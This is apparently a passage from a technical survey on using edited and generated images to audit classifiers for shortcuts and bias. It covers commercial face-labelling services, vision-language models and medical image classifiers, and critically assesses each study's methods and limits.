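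Sorted pictures have the opposite weakness. They show which attributes correlate with a high score, but an attribute can do so without affecting the classifier. This may partly explain the 93% for block shape, because shape visibly correlated with the legs throughout the data. Some people missed the colour shortcut because they expected a relevant attribute to hold in every picture, and ruled out colour after seeing one red animal in the wrong column.

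In the table, redrawing the block shape, the weaker planted shortcut, flipped 3.9% of the answers, while changing the posture, which had no link to the animal, flipped about 3.5%. Flip rate alone therefore barely distinguishes this shortcut from noise. However, changes in shape tended to push the score in the same direction each time, and changes in posture did not.

### From strong planted shortcuts to weak natural ones

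Nearly all of these experiments planted links of 98% or more. Natural links are usually weaker, so classifiers may depend on them much less, and smaller differences take more edited images to detect. Distinguishing the 43% in the xGEMs experiment from the comparison classifier's 17% would take about 45 edited faces per classifier, by the usual standard of an 80% chance of finding a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If a weak shortcut raised the rate from 7% to 9%, detecting the difference would take about 2,900 per classifier.

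Using more pictures does not remove the generator's systematic errors, however. The 7% and 8% in the smile experiment came from a classifier with no planted link to gender, which suggests that the editing process sometimes changes gender or that the judge of gender makes mistakes. A natural shortcut with an effect smaller than this background will not stand out, no matter how large the sample is. When the shortcut is planted, researchers can use the comparison classifier to measure the background. An auditor of an existing system has to build a substitute for that classifier, perhaps by training a similar one on balanced data, which requires examples of the rare combinations of attributes.

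Planted shortcuts also tend to be simple. A copyright tag sits in one corner and varies in one way, while gender involves the jaw, brows, make-up, hairstyle and more. In Delzer and Bender's results, the classifier with the tag did much worse in its worst group than the one with gender (7.3% against 38.2%), so it evidently depended more on its shortcut. It was also easier to correct. The best method other than CFKD raised the group average by 17 points for the tag and by 2 for gender. A method that works on tags and coloured squares may therefore not work on more complex shortcuts.

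A method's failure on a strong planted shortcut is better evidence of how it will do on weaker ones than its success is. A search that misses a shortcut present in 98% of the training data is unlikely to find a weaker one, which is a good reason to be wary of Li and Xu's search. Across its 480 planted settings, it did no better on average than random directions. DiDAE did find its planted water jets, but they were perfectly linked to the label, so the result doesn't show that it can find weaker shortcuts. Finding a method's limit would require planting the same shortcut at several strengths, measuring how much the classifier actually depends on it each time, and seeing where the method stops working. Xing and colleagues' ten X-ray classifiers come close to this for an attribute chosen in advance, but methods that search for shortcuts still need to be tested this way.

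Some shortcuts arise without being planted. Using faces 1,024 pixels wide, Zeid and Bender found that edits of blond hair also changed blue eyes, which often go with blond hair, and that FastDiME did not reveal this at low resolution. The classifier may be using eye colour as a shortcut, but the evidence is a handful of pictures. The next step is to edit eye colour alone and measure how much the classifier's output changes.

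The follicles are a stronger case because the correlation between size and stage was not planted and is weaker, at about 0.62 compared with 0.96 in the planted datasets. In Delzer and Bender's study, CFKD raised the group average from 72.5% to 83.9%. Retraining the last layer on real images, balanced so that size no longer predicted stage, raised it to 82.7%. This second repair targeted size specifically and used no generated images, so it supports the diagnosis that the classifier relied on size independently of the edits. It also suggests that the edits were hardly necessary once there were enough real images of small mature follicles and large immature ones. The test set had only about 150 images, and one image in its smallest group would shift the average by about two points, more than the difference between the two repairs.

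## Audits of commercial and general-purpose vision systems

Many of the search methods described so far require a copy of the classifier, which the auditor of a commercial service usually doesn't have. The company runs the system on its own computers, and the auditor can only send images and read the outputs.

An auditor without a copy of the model cannot compute its gradients, which rules out methods such as DiME and ACE in their usual form, as well as the generator training in StylEx. The auditor could train an imitation on the service's outputs and use the imitation's gradients instead, but this takes many queries and the imitation may be poor. Editing an attribute chosen in advance still works, because it needs only two outputs from the service per photograph.

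Vision services often give coarse answers. A service may return a label such as "nurse" only when its internal score passes a threshold, so most scores are missing and the auditor cannot calculate the sensitivity. The auditor can still measure the flip rate, but this requires many photographs, preferably with the same edit applied at several strengths.

A company may also replace the system without notice. If it does so after the auditor sends the original photographs but before the edited ones, the effects of the update will look like effects of the edit. Sending all versions of each photograph together, in random order, largely prevents this. Resending a fixed set of photographs every few weeks can reveal an update, but the audit's findings still apply only to the version of the system that was tested.

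### Gender and race on a sliding scale

*Gender Slopes* (Joo and Kärkkäinen, 2020) audited the image-labelling services of Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai. Like AttGAN, its image editor has an encoder and a decoder. During training, another network learns to predict the person's gender from the encoder's output, while the encoder learns to prevent this. The decoder therefore has to get gender from a separate number, which the user can raise or lower gradually.

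They kept only the changes to facial skin and pasted them into the original photograph, so the hair, clothes and background stayed the same. They also modelled attributes that correlate with gender, such as smiling and age, and held these fixed. The gender scale ran from −2 (most feminine) to 2 (most masculine), although training had covered only −1 to 1. They made seven versions of each photograph for gender and five for race. The 64,500 originals came from image searches for 129 occupations.

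For each label, Joo and Kärkkäinen calculated the share of pictures that received it at each step, divided this by the share at the neutral midpoint, and fitted a straight line to the results. The method works with coarse outputs because it uses only the presence or absence of a label. A slope of 0.1 means that each unit towards "masculine" increases the label's share by 10% of its share at the midpoint.

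| Service | More frequent on feminine faces | More frequent on masculine faces |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | nurse (−0.031) | attorney (0.113), executive (0.055) |
| Google | fashion model (−0.262), secretary (−0.140), nurse (−0.073) | blue-collar worker (0.056), engineer (0.038) |
| IBM | television reporter (−0.155), nurse (−0.046) | scientist (0.254), cardiologist (0.140) |
| Clarifai | secretary (−0.273), receptionist (−0.268) | film director (0.342), surgeon (0.087) |

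Over the whole scale, the frequency of IBM's "scientist" label rose from about half its neutral value to one and a half times that value. The frequency of Amazon's "nurse" label changed by only about 12%. The clothes and setting were the same in every version, so a uniform or a laboratory cannot explain the differences.

In the race edits, Google's "beauty" (0.060) and Clarifai's "beautiful" (0.074) became more frequent as faces became whiter. IBM's "President of the United States" (−0.367) and "first lady" (−0.323) became more frequent as faces became blacker. The IBM labels may reflect the faces' resemblance to Barack and Michelle Obama more than any general association between race and office.

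There is good evidence that the services used the face to guess the occupation, but it is less clear which part of the face they used. An edit limited to skin can still add eye make-up or blusher, and Joo and Kärkkäinen report no human ratings of the edited faces. They list only labels with a slope above 0.03 and a p-value below 0.001 and do not say how many labels they tested, so the slopes do not show how common such dependence was. They suggest that the services learned this dependence from unbalanced pictures online. In their own search results, 86% of the nurses were women and 92% of the chief executives were men, but the companies' training data are unknown.

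These slopes describe the services as they were in 2020. The companies may have retrained, replaced or withdrawn them since, so the slopes can't be used to infer what the services return in late 2026.

### Filtering out failed edits

Ramesh, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Counterfactual Faces*, discarded most of their edits before using them. They first generated 4,800 faces with a diffusion model, using the names of 800 celebrities, 100 for each combination of two sexes and four ethnic groups (East Asian, Indian, Black and white). They then tried to add each of 19 attributes, such as sunglasses, a goatee or red lipstick, to every face. This gave 91,200 edited pictures, which went through two filters:

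1. A classifier trained on deliberately over-edited faces rejected distorted pictures. Ramesh and colleagues set it to catch at least 97% of them.
2. GPT-4o, a language model that reads images, listed the attributes before and after the edit, and a separate network estimated age. A picture passed only if the requested attribute was new and the others had stayed the same. The rules made exceptions for attributes that overlap or conflict, such as a face mask that hides a moustache.

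Only 15,542 pictures, or 17%, passed both filters. To check the filters, Ramesh and colleagues showed people 751 of these pictures alongside the originals, and 75% met the requirements. That is a lenient count, because a picture needed only one participant's approval and got a second round if it failed the first. Some kinds of edit failed much more often. None of the five sampled attempts to make Black men look younger succeeded, and the same was true of Black women and Indian men.

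Researchers used edited pictures to test a vision model that others had extracted from Instagram's Android app by reverse engineering. The model scores each picture for hundreds of concepts. A model that runs on the phone is easier to audit than an online service because the auditor can keep a copy of one version and read its scores directly.

Adding sunglasses raised the "sunglass" score by 0.68 for East Asian men but only 0.39 for Black women. A face mask lowered the "face" score by 0.09 for Black men, 0.11 for white men and between 0.16 and 0.22 for the other six groups. Most of these edits change the attribute that the concept describes, so they do not test for shortcuts. The model responded more strongly to the right attribute in some groups than in others, but differences between the starting pictures may explain this. For example, a thick beard raised the "beard" score by only 0.13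 for Indian men, perhaps because many of them already had some facial hair.

Ramesh and colleagues say they left out combinations of group and attribute for which people approved fewer than half of the sampled edits, but their table of results includes several. For example, it lists a rise of 0.69 in the "beard" score for East Asian women with thick beards, although people approved none of the five edits they saw.

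### Asking a model who earns more

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and answers in words. An auditor can ask it almost anything, so the result depends on the question as well as the edit. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* shows how much the question matters. It uses 48 photographs of people at work, eight for each of six occupations. An instruction-following image editor made ten versions of each photograph, one for each combination of five racial groups and two genders, for a total of 480 pictures.

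In one task, the model was given two versions of the same photograph and asked to choose the person who seemed to earn more, be better educated, or be more comfortable to approach for directions. The experimenters asked each question twice, reversing the order of the pictures, and kept the answer only if the model chose the same person both times. For each pair of groups, they measured how far the result was from an even split. A distance of 50 points means that the model chose the same group every time.

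| Question | Comparisons discarded | Average distance from an even split, four models | Gender usually chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 13% | 38 to 43 points | Men |
| More education | 9% | 18 to 42 points | Men for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mixed for Llama 3.2 and Qwen3-VL |
| More comfortable to approach | 35% | 18 to 29 points | Women |

In 79% of the pairings on income, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same group more than 90% of the time. It usually chose White men and rarely chose Black women.

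These numbers do not show that the model would treat people this way, because it was prompted to estimate how people in society might judge others from their appearance, "even if these judgments may reflect stereotypes". A model that has learned the stereotypes and follows the instruction will reproduce them. A forced choice also does not measure the size of a difference, since a person whose income the model always rated one dollar higher would win every comparison.

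In the other two tasks, the models saw one picture and chose a salary bracket or a level of education, without being asked for society's opinion. On average, they put men in higher salary brackets. However, after the experimenters allowed for the small number of photographs, the gender gap was clearly different from zero in only one of eight combinations of model and question.

In the last task, which resembles a real decision, the model received a portrait, an occupation and a short biography without names or gendered pronouns, and had to recommend a salary. Each model was tested on 24,000 cases, which combined 80 portraits with 50 biographies for each of six occupations. Llama 3.2's recommendations differed by race in all six occupations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in three. For GPT-5, only one of 18 tests of race, gender and their combination reached the usual 5% threshold, about what chance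 alone would produce, although the income comparisons alone would lead one to expect a large effect. According to the study, a few very large salaries and effects in opposite directions can hide real differences, so this is weak evidence that GPT-5 ignores the face.

The edits were cleaner than many in earlier experiments. The average pixel difference was 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it, and GPT-4o recognised the intended race and gender in 97.9% of the pictures it checked. About 12% of the versions showed a different expression from most other versions of the same photograph. This could affect answers to the question about approaching someone, but excluding those versions hardly changed the pattern. The instructions also let the editor change hairstyle and accessories where necessary, so the edits were not strictly "face-only", and a gender edit may include longer hair.

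As a harder test, the experimenters remade 120 pictures with a second editor and repeated the single-picture questions. For several models, the average gap between men and women within an occupation had the same sign under both editors only half the time, no better than chance. There were just two photographs per occupation, so random variation may account for much of the disagreement. Even so, the direction of an effect in one occupation is unreliable if it comes from a single editor.

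### Editing the evidence that a model cites

A vision-language model can also explain its answer, which gives auditors a new way to choose what to edit. In *EDCT-Bench*, Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026) ask a model a question about a picture and then ask for its reasons. Another language model extracts the visual features mentioned in the explanation, and an image editor changes up to two of them, one after the other. In one example, the model gave the strings as its reason for recognising a racket. After the editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still mentioned the strings.

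An edit may leave the answer unchanged. If a model recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, it can still call the object a car after the headlights are removed, but its explanation should no longer cite them. A language model therefore checks the new answer and explanation against the edited picture, and the response scores 1 only if both fit.

The benchmark has 300 pairs of pictures and questions: 160 about everyday scenes, 80 about driving and 60 about the position and orientation of objects. Of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average score, 0.60, and Gemma 3 had the lowest, 0.44. The questions about position and orientation were the hardest for every model, with scores from 0.22 to 0.43.

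Ding and colleagues checked the automatic judgments against those of two people on 100 edits. The two people agreed on 88% of the edits, and the automatic judgment matched theirs in 94% of the cases where they agreed. Replacing both the judge and the model that extracts the features still lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 0.06 to 0.08, while replacing the image editor changed it by about 0.01. The best model led the next best by only 0.03, so the ranking is less certain than the finding that all six models often fail.

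The check on the edits is fairly loose. More than 10% of the pixels in the intended region must change, but up to 30% of those elsewhere may change too. A model may fail because it answered from a general expectation that rackets have strings, or because it misread the altered surface. Ding and colleagues accept that a pass does not prove that the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. The test is therefore better at exposing a wrong explanation than at identifying which attributes the answer depends on.

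### Edited photographs and faces generated afresh

Auditors can avoid editing by generating a new face for every condition. Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, generated 26,400 faces with two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The prompts followed the pattern "Front photo of a happy Black woman", using either one of ten attribute words, such as "happy", "unhappy", "intelligent" and "unintelligent", or none. They cropped the pictures to the face and ran three gender classifiers on them. The table gives the accuracy of two of the classifiers on women's faces from the older version of Stable Diffusion.

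| Word in the prompt | InsightFace | DeepFace |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 84.8% | 68.7% |
| Unhappy | 28.5% | 11.3% |
| Intelligent | 76.2% | 64.0% |
| Unintelligent | 32.8% | 18.5% |
| None | 80.9% | 51.1% |

Accuracy on men's faces varied much less. Most of the pictures of "unhappy women" must have contained usable signs of gender, because the third classifier, FairFace, labelled 91.3% of them as women while getting almost all the men right. This makes it less likely that many of them failed to look like women, which was possible because the correct answer was simply the word in the prompt.

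The design cannot show what made the other two classifiers fail. Changing "happy" to "unhappy" produces a different person, so much more than the expression changes. Doh and colleagues found that negative words generally produced older faces. In the newer generator, unhappy women also looked less groomed and wore no make-up. The 56-point drop for InsightFace could come from the frown, the wrinkles, the missing make-up or some combination. An auditor could begin to separate these possible causes by taking an image of one happy woman and changing only her mouth, then only her make-up.

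Generating new faces can reveal a large failure but does not establish its cause, as with comparisons of different groups of real people. With generated faces, the generator's own associations also determine which attributes change together.

### The objection to editing race and gender

Several of these audits describe their edits as changes of race or gender. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that a similar, common method of detecting discrimination rests on a misunderstanding of what race is. In that method, researchers present candidates with identical credentials, vary a sign of race, and treat any difference in outcome as the effect of race.

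In Kohler-Hausmann's view, race is a social category that slavery, segregation and other practices created, and skin colour is only one of its signs. These practices also affect how people interpret everything else about a person. If changing a sign of race changes what the same credentials mean to an employer, then two candidates with those credentials differ in more than race. This problem is conceptual, so a better method of changing the sign would not solve it.

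Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make the same argument about causal diagrams. Such diagrams assume modularity, which means that one link can be changed without changing the rest. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask what it would mean to isolate the effect of being Catholic from belief in the resurrection, Sunday Mass and the role of the Pope, since these are part of what Catholicism is rather than effects of it.

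Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is graduate admission at Berkeley, where 44% of male applicants but only 35% of female applicants were successful. The gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it disappeared within departments. A causal diagram treats sex and choice of department as separate things, with the first influencing the second. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the association of mathematics with men is part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman, so removing it would change the category. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) extends the criticism to machine learning more widely and concludes that counterfactual methods in the field may need an incoherent theory of what race is.

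For faces, the objection is that no editor, however good, could change gender and nothing else. Long hair, make-up and a smooth chin are much of what makes viewers see a woman, so changing them is part of a gender edit, not a side effect.

When Denton and colleagues tested their smile detector, they chose not to edit the attribute that CelebA labels "Male". The label treats gender as binary and visually obvious, and the celebrities in the dataset show a narrow range of gender expression. An edit would have changed a particular set of features that people commonly read as signs of gender. They recommended editing only observable characteristics, such as a beard, and argued that such edits do not claim to change a person's social group.

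This reply works for the narrow question of what a classifier relies on, because a classifier computes its output from pixels, and two pictures can differ in lipstick whatever one believes about gender. Denton and colleagues claim more than they need to in saying that such features do not constitute a social group, since Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could answer that wearing lipstick is partly what being a woman means in a given society. The test works whichever side is right, as long as the investigator reports an effect of lipstick.

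The reply applies well to Ramesh and colleagues' edits of sunglasses and beards, because people can check whether the sunglasses or beard is there. Their comparisons between ethnic groups use different generated people, whose faces may differ in many ways, rather than edits.

Joo and Kärkkäinen's editor changed whatever facial skin features separated men from women in celebrity photographs, and this changed how often IBM's service returned "scientist". The service's dependence on the face is real and troubling, but it is not the effect of gender as such, because the edit left out hair, clothes and everything else by which people recognise gender. Editing a different set of features could have given a different slope.

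The vision-language study fares worse because its editor received an instruction such as "Black female", which did not specify which features to change. Another model confirmed that the result looked right. The signs of the effects were unstable under a second editor, as one would expect if the two editors changed different sets of features, though this may also be noise. To find out what the vision-language models respond to, an auditor would have to edit skin colour, hair and facial shape separately. Muthukumar and colleagues' experiment with skin brightness is a simple example.

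Some researchers prefer to say they vary perceived race rather than race itself. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) note that such studies commonly equate the effect of perceived race with discrimination, and that the results could establish or discredit claims in court. Editing a face can show that a salary recommendation depends on facial appearance. Deciding whether that dependence is wrongful discrimination takes a further argument about what the category means and what fairness requires.

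A null result is even easier to misread. Suppose a hiring model ignores the face but gives lower scores to applicants who took several years off to raise children. Editing the portraits would not change its recommendations, but the model would still put many women at a disadvantage.

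## Audits of medical image classifiers

Edits to medical images are harder to check than edits to faces, because it takes training to judge whether an edit has added fluid around a lung. Investigators who use classifiers to check such edits find that the classifiers disagree. Xing and colleagues had six public classifiers judge the same edited chest X-rays, and the share judged to show fluid successfully added or removed ranged from 32% to 47%. Their own checking classifier had put it at 66%. The six classifiers ranked the editing methods almost identically, so such scores can help to choose an editor, but a success rate from one classifier is weak evidence of how often the edits work.

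Even an image that convinces a specialist can differ from the original in unintended ways, so realism doesn't prove that an edit is sound. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* reports that radiologists detected few generated X-rays when they saw them one at a time.

Medical image datasets usually label the disease and a few facts such as age and sex, but rarely skin texture or the position of the collarbones, so investigators can't use labels to find those attribute directions. Classifiers can rely on traces of the hospital, like the metal token in the pneumonia X-rays, or traces of treatment instead of the disease itself. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes classifiers for collapsed lungs that relied on chest drains, which doctors insert after diagnosis. Another group found that a skin-cancer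 classifier approved for sale in Europe responded to the violet ink of surgical markings. They needed no generator for this test because they applied the ink to real skin and compared the classifier's outputs before and after.

### COVID-19 and the letters on an X-ray

During the pandemic, many research groups reported classifiers that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that several groups had taken their positive images from one set of sources and their negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources perfectly predicted the disease in those datasets.

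One rebuilt dataset combined 408 positive images, many cropped from publications, with 112,120 negative images from one US hospital. A classifier trained on it had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources but only 0.76 on a second dataset. For a classifier trained on the second dataset, the AUCs were 0.995 on new images from that dataset's sources and 0.70 on the first dataset. The second dataset came from a single region, but its positive and negative images were from separate collections.

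To see how the collections differed, they trained a CycleGAN, an image-translation system with two generators. One turns positive X-rays into images that pass for negative ones, and the other does the reverse. The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also changed the letters marking the patient's left or right side, other annotations, and the brightness of the borders.

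The CycleGAN was trained without the classifier, so these changes show only how the collections differ. The classifier reliably gave the translated images the new label. The changes must therefore have included most of what the classifier used, but because the translation altered everything at once, the result does not show which changes mattered.

They manually edited X-rays to test two features they suspected the classifier relied on. Swapping the side markers between a negative and a positive X-ray raised the estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative one from about one in a million to just under 50%, and lowered it for the positive one from 99.995% to 98.8%. With a threshold of 50%, neither classification would flip, so a flip rate would have missed this strong dependence. Swapping random patches of the same size had a smaller effect in nearly all of 1,000 trials. Moving the shoulders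 to the top corners, where they appeared in many positive images, also raised the estimated probability. Both effects recurred in a random sample of X-rays.

The experimenters cropped each X-ray to its centre to remove the markers and retrained the classifier, but accuracy on the other dataset did not improve, probably because the network relied on other shortcuts instead. They had more success with a third dataset, whose positive and negative images came from the same hospitals over the same period. Training on it raised the AUC on the first dataset from 0.70 to 0.80, although it had only about a twentieth as many images as the second.

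Testing at a new hospital can also miss a shortcut that exists at both hospitals. In both original datasets, men were more likely than women to be positive for COVID-19, so a classifier that used sex would keep some of its advantage. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found that the same kind of network could predict sex accurately from X-rays and judged that their COVID-19 classifiers probably used it. As with the probes for race, a network's ability to predict sex is weak evidence that the classifiers used it.

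### Two dermatologists and 960 pairs of pictures

Side markers are easy to recognise once somebody points them out, but naming the attributes of a skin lesion takes expertise. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) had dermatologists describe what a generator had changed. The researchers audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. They extracted two of the classifiers from the Android installation files of smartphone apps. A third was a smaller, retrained version of a competition winner.

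DeGrave and colleagues adapted Progressive Exaggeration, Singla and colleagues' method for redrawing faces to match a requested classifier score. The original method pushes each picture to resemble real pictures with the requested score, which can add attributes that often accompany a high score even if the classifier does not use them. DeGrave and colleagues made this less likely by requiring the result to resemble real pictures in general. They trained ten generators, one per classifier for each of two kinds of image: ordinary photographs and dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument.

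A generator produced two versions of each original image, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. The dermatologists compared these versions with each other, not with the original, so any artifacts that the generator adds to every image should appear in both.

Two board-certified dermatologists, each with six years' experience, examined 192 pairs for each classifier, or 960 in all. They didn't know which classifier a pair came from or which version the classifier had labeled malignant. At first they described the differences in their own words. The auditors then grouped these descriptions into a list, which the dermatologists used for the remaining pairs and could add to. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the whole set took each dermatologist roughly 24 hours.

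The difference they noted most often was darker pigment in the lesion, which usually made the answer more malignant, as it would for a dermatologist. The exception was a classifier called ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, a type it had never been trained on. Other differences lay outside the lesion:

- Brown spots on the surrounding skin pushed some classifiers towards "malignant" and others towards "benign".
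- Hair usually went with "benign" in dermoscopic images but sometimes with "malignant" in ordinary photographs.
- A pinker background appeared in up to 42% of the dermoscopic pairs for one classifier, and its direction also varied between classifiers.

These frequencies do not measure how strongly a classifier depends on an attribute. Both dermatologists may overlook a small change in texture that has a large effect on the score, while a change of colour is easy to notice.

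Colour was also the only attribute that the auditors could check on real images. They shifted the colour of 20,260 dermoscopic images by simple arithmetic and ran all five classifiers on the shifted images. Pinker images lowered the malignancy score of DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier, and raised that of Scanoma, one of the apps. Both results matched those from the generated pairs. This is strong evidence for the effect of colour, because the arithmetic cannot have reproduced the generators' errors. No comparable tool could add an irregular pigment network without changing anything else, so the findings about most other attributes depend on the generated images.

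In ordinary photographs, the malignant version often had darker background skin, especially for the classifier trained only on light skin. Two experts could not determine whether the change represented darker skin or dimmer lighting, and the generators may mix the two. DeGrave and colleagues consider either a problem for patients with dark skin, partly because cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately. A classifier that depends on skin tone needs training data with more varied patients, while one that depends on lighting needs more varied photography.

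### A panel for eyes and chests

The same approach can be used where no specialist knows what to look for. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2024) applies StylEx, which uses the classifier to help train a generator, to photographs of the outer eye and retina and to chest X-rays. A panel of clinicians, social scientists and other specialists interpreted the attributes StylEx found. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) describe the results for eight prediction tasks in a summary with the same title.

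Some tasks served as positive controls because doctors already knew which signs the classifier should use. StylEx found spoke-like opacities for cataracts, widened retinal veins for smoking, and an enlarged left ventricle for abnormal chest X-rays. These results show that the procedure can recover known signs, but they do not measure how many it misses.

Other attributes were unexpected. In photographs of the outer eye, thicker and denser eyeliner was associated with a lower predicted level of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Make-up is more common among women, who tend to have less haemoglobin than men, so the classifier was probably using eyeliner as a marker of sex. A clinician looking only for signs of anaemia might have dismissed the eyeliner as an artefact of the generator, which is a good reason to include social scientists on the panel.

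For a classifier that predicted patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, one attribute was the apparent position of the collarbones, which also depends on whether staff X-ray a patient standing or in bed. The researchers found that the proportions of these two views in the real data differed by race in the direction the attribute suggested, so the classifier could have used the view as a shortcut. To show that it did, they would have had to change the view of each X-ray and measure the classifier's response.

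### A shortcut between the view and the disease

Xing and colleagues' editor makes that kind of change. It also suits medicine because it needs few images from the hospital under study. They trained a generator on one large collection of chest X-rays and then adapted it to another. When they adapted it using only 5% of the second collection, edits to the X-ray view succeeded in 99% of cases, compared with 68% for a generator trained from scratch on the same images.

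Xing and colleagues' ten classifiers for fluid around the lungs changed between 11% and 47% of their answers when the editor switched the view, depending on how strongly the training data linked fluid to view. However, the classifiers' AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. The researchers conclude that the edits reveal a shortcut that measuring accuracy does not when the test images share the training images' bias.

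The principle is correct, but the paper's results illustrate it imperfectly. In the most biased training set, the view alone would predict fluid with an AUC of about 0.96. A classifier that relied on the view should have scored very well on test images with the same link between view and fluid. The classifier's actual AUC was much lower, which suggests that the link was weaker in the test images. The AUC also fell as the training sets became more biased, so test performance did give some warning, though nobody could have identified the cause from it.

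They then tried to remove the shortcut by adding view-switched X-rays to the training data. This experiment used newly trained classifiers, so the rates differ slightly from those above.

| Link in the training data | Fluid among patients in bed / standing | Answers changed by the edit: before, after | AUC on real images: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 9.9% / 17.9% | 7.0%, 8.5% | 0.841, 0.852 |
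| Middle | 3.8% / 39.7% | 25.3%, 10.1% | 0.816, 0.819 |
| Strongest | 0.6% / 81.0% | 59.3%, 11.5% | 0.703, 0.712 |

Training on the edited images nearly eliminated the extra response to the view, but accuracy on real images hardly changed. The classifiers may have learned to ignore the view without getting better at recognising fluid. They may also have learned to ignore the way the editor renders a view. To guard against this, Xing and colleagues used one version of their editor for the training images and another for the audit. This helps, but related editors can render views in similar ways. For the strongest link, duplicating the rare combinations of fluid and view gave the best AUC, 0.734, but 46.8% of answers still changed with the edit. Even the weakest link was not zero, as the first row shows, so some of its 7% may reflect a real dependence on the view.

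Xing and colleagues accept that real data probably violate the editor's assumption that no hidden factor influences both the listed attributes and the rest of the image. Severe illness could easily be such a factor. It keeps patients in bed, which affects the view from which they are imaged, and more of them have tubes and monitoring wires. An editor that has learned from these images may remove the tubes when it changes the view, and a classifier that relies on tubes would then seem to rely on the view. Labels for the tubes would help. On a collection that labels such devices, Xing and colleagues edited them separately with a success rate of 73%.

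### Counterfactuals without a generator

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object to using a generator at all, because it means explaining one model that people don't understand with another. When an edited image changes the classifier's answer, the change may reflect what the generator learned about diseased images rather than the classifier's decision boundary.

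They found an example of such a habit in a generative adversarial network that turned healthy images into diseased ones. Its pictures resembled one another much more than the originals did, as if it gave every patient nearly the same disease. Their alternative takes its material from real images:

1. For each training image that the classifier calls diseased, it covers different parts of the image and finds a minimal set of pixels that keeps the answer "diseased" by itself. A stricter version also requires that covering these pixels changes the answer.
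2. For an image that the classifier calls healthy, it finds the most similar diseased image and lists the values of that image's key pixels.
3. It places a small rectangle on the healthy image and moves the pixels inside it, step by step, towards the nearest values on the list, until the answer changes.
4. If the answer has not changed when the picture reaches a set distance from the original, it tries a larger rectangle. After a success, it smooths the outline.

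They tested this on 560 slices from brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions. Under fairly tight limits on how much an image could change, the stricter version flipped the classifier's answer for 85% of the brain slices and 67% of the skin lesions, more than either of two generative methods. With looser limits, the generative methods flipped more answers on skin lesions. The comparison favours small changes, which only the new method is designed to find.

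The method needs no extra training and always gives the same result for the same image. An investigator can trace the new pixel values to a real patient's image and choose where to place the rectangle. The investigator can therefore test, for instance, whether a change at the site of a missed tumour would have been enough for the classifier to report one.

But the method takes only pixel values from other images, not their arrangement. It can brighten a patch of a brain scan, but it cannot draw a pigment network, make a patient look older or turn a standing X-ray into one taken in bed, so it cannot replace a generative editor for testing a chosen attribute that affects the whole image. It also needs varied examples of disease to take values from.

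Kelly and colleagues do not require an edit to be medically plausible, and they consider it useful to expose a classifier that reports disease after a meaningless change. Such a result does reveal a weakness. But a smudge that no real scan contains may change the classifier's answer by exploiting a quirk of the network, as an adversarial example does, and reveal little about how it classifies ordinary patients. A generator is supposed to make edits realistic, but it also introduces its own biases. It is not yet known whether clinicians find the new pictures useful, since Kelly and colleagues leave that test to future work.

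The objection to generators is most serious when all the evidence comes from a single one. It does not explain why Xing and colleagues' ten classifiers responded differently to the same editor, or why simple colour arithmetic reproduced what the dermatologists had seen. An investigator who can swap a marker or shift a colour directly can use that edit as an easy check on the generator.

### When a surprising attribute may be a sign of disease

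In medicine, an attribute that looks like a shortcut may turn out to be a sign that doctors had overlooked, whereas a gender classifier that uses make-up has plainly learned something other than facial structure. Lang and Cole-Lewis report that paler eyelid margins were associated with higher predicted HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. Earlier research had linked diabetes to disease of the oil glands in the eyelids, so the paler margins could be a real effect of the condition, but they could also be a marker of age or of how the photographs were taken.

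More edited pictures can show that the classifier responds to pale eyelids, but not whether pale eyelids go with high blood sugar in patients, or why. The first step in finding out is to have people who do not know the blood results rate the eyelids in real photographs, then compare patients of the same age and sex.

Age alone could make pale eyelids more common among people with high blood sugar. Suppose 60% of older people and 20% of younger people have pale eyelids, regardless of blood sugar. If 80% of people with high blood sugar are older, but only 30% of other people are, then pale eyelids will occur in 52% of people with high blood sugar and 32% of the rest. This 20-point difference comes entirely from age and disappears within each age group. If a difference remained within age groups, the next step would be to test whether it also appeared with other cameras and in other clinics.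 Following patients over time would be even more informative, for example to see whether their eyelids change as their blood sugar comes under control.

Eyeliner would probably fail the first of these tests, since there is little reason to expect it to predict haemoglobin among women of the same age. Chest drains are a harder case because they would pass many of the tests. A drain is strong evidence of a collapsed lung at any hospital, with any scanner and in patients of any age, but only because a doctor has already diagnosed the collapse. The deciding evidence is therefore the classifier's accuracy on untreated patients.

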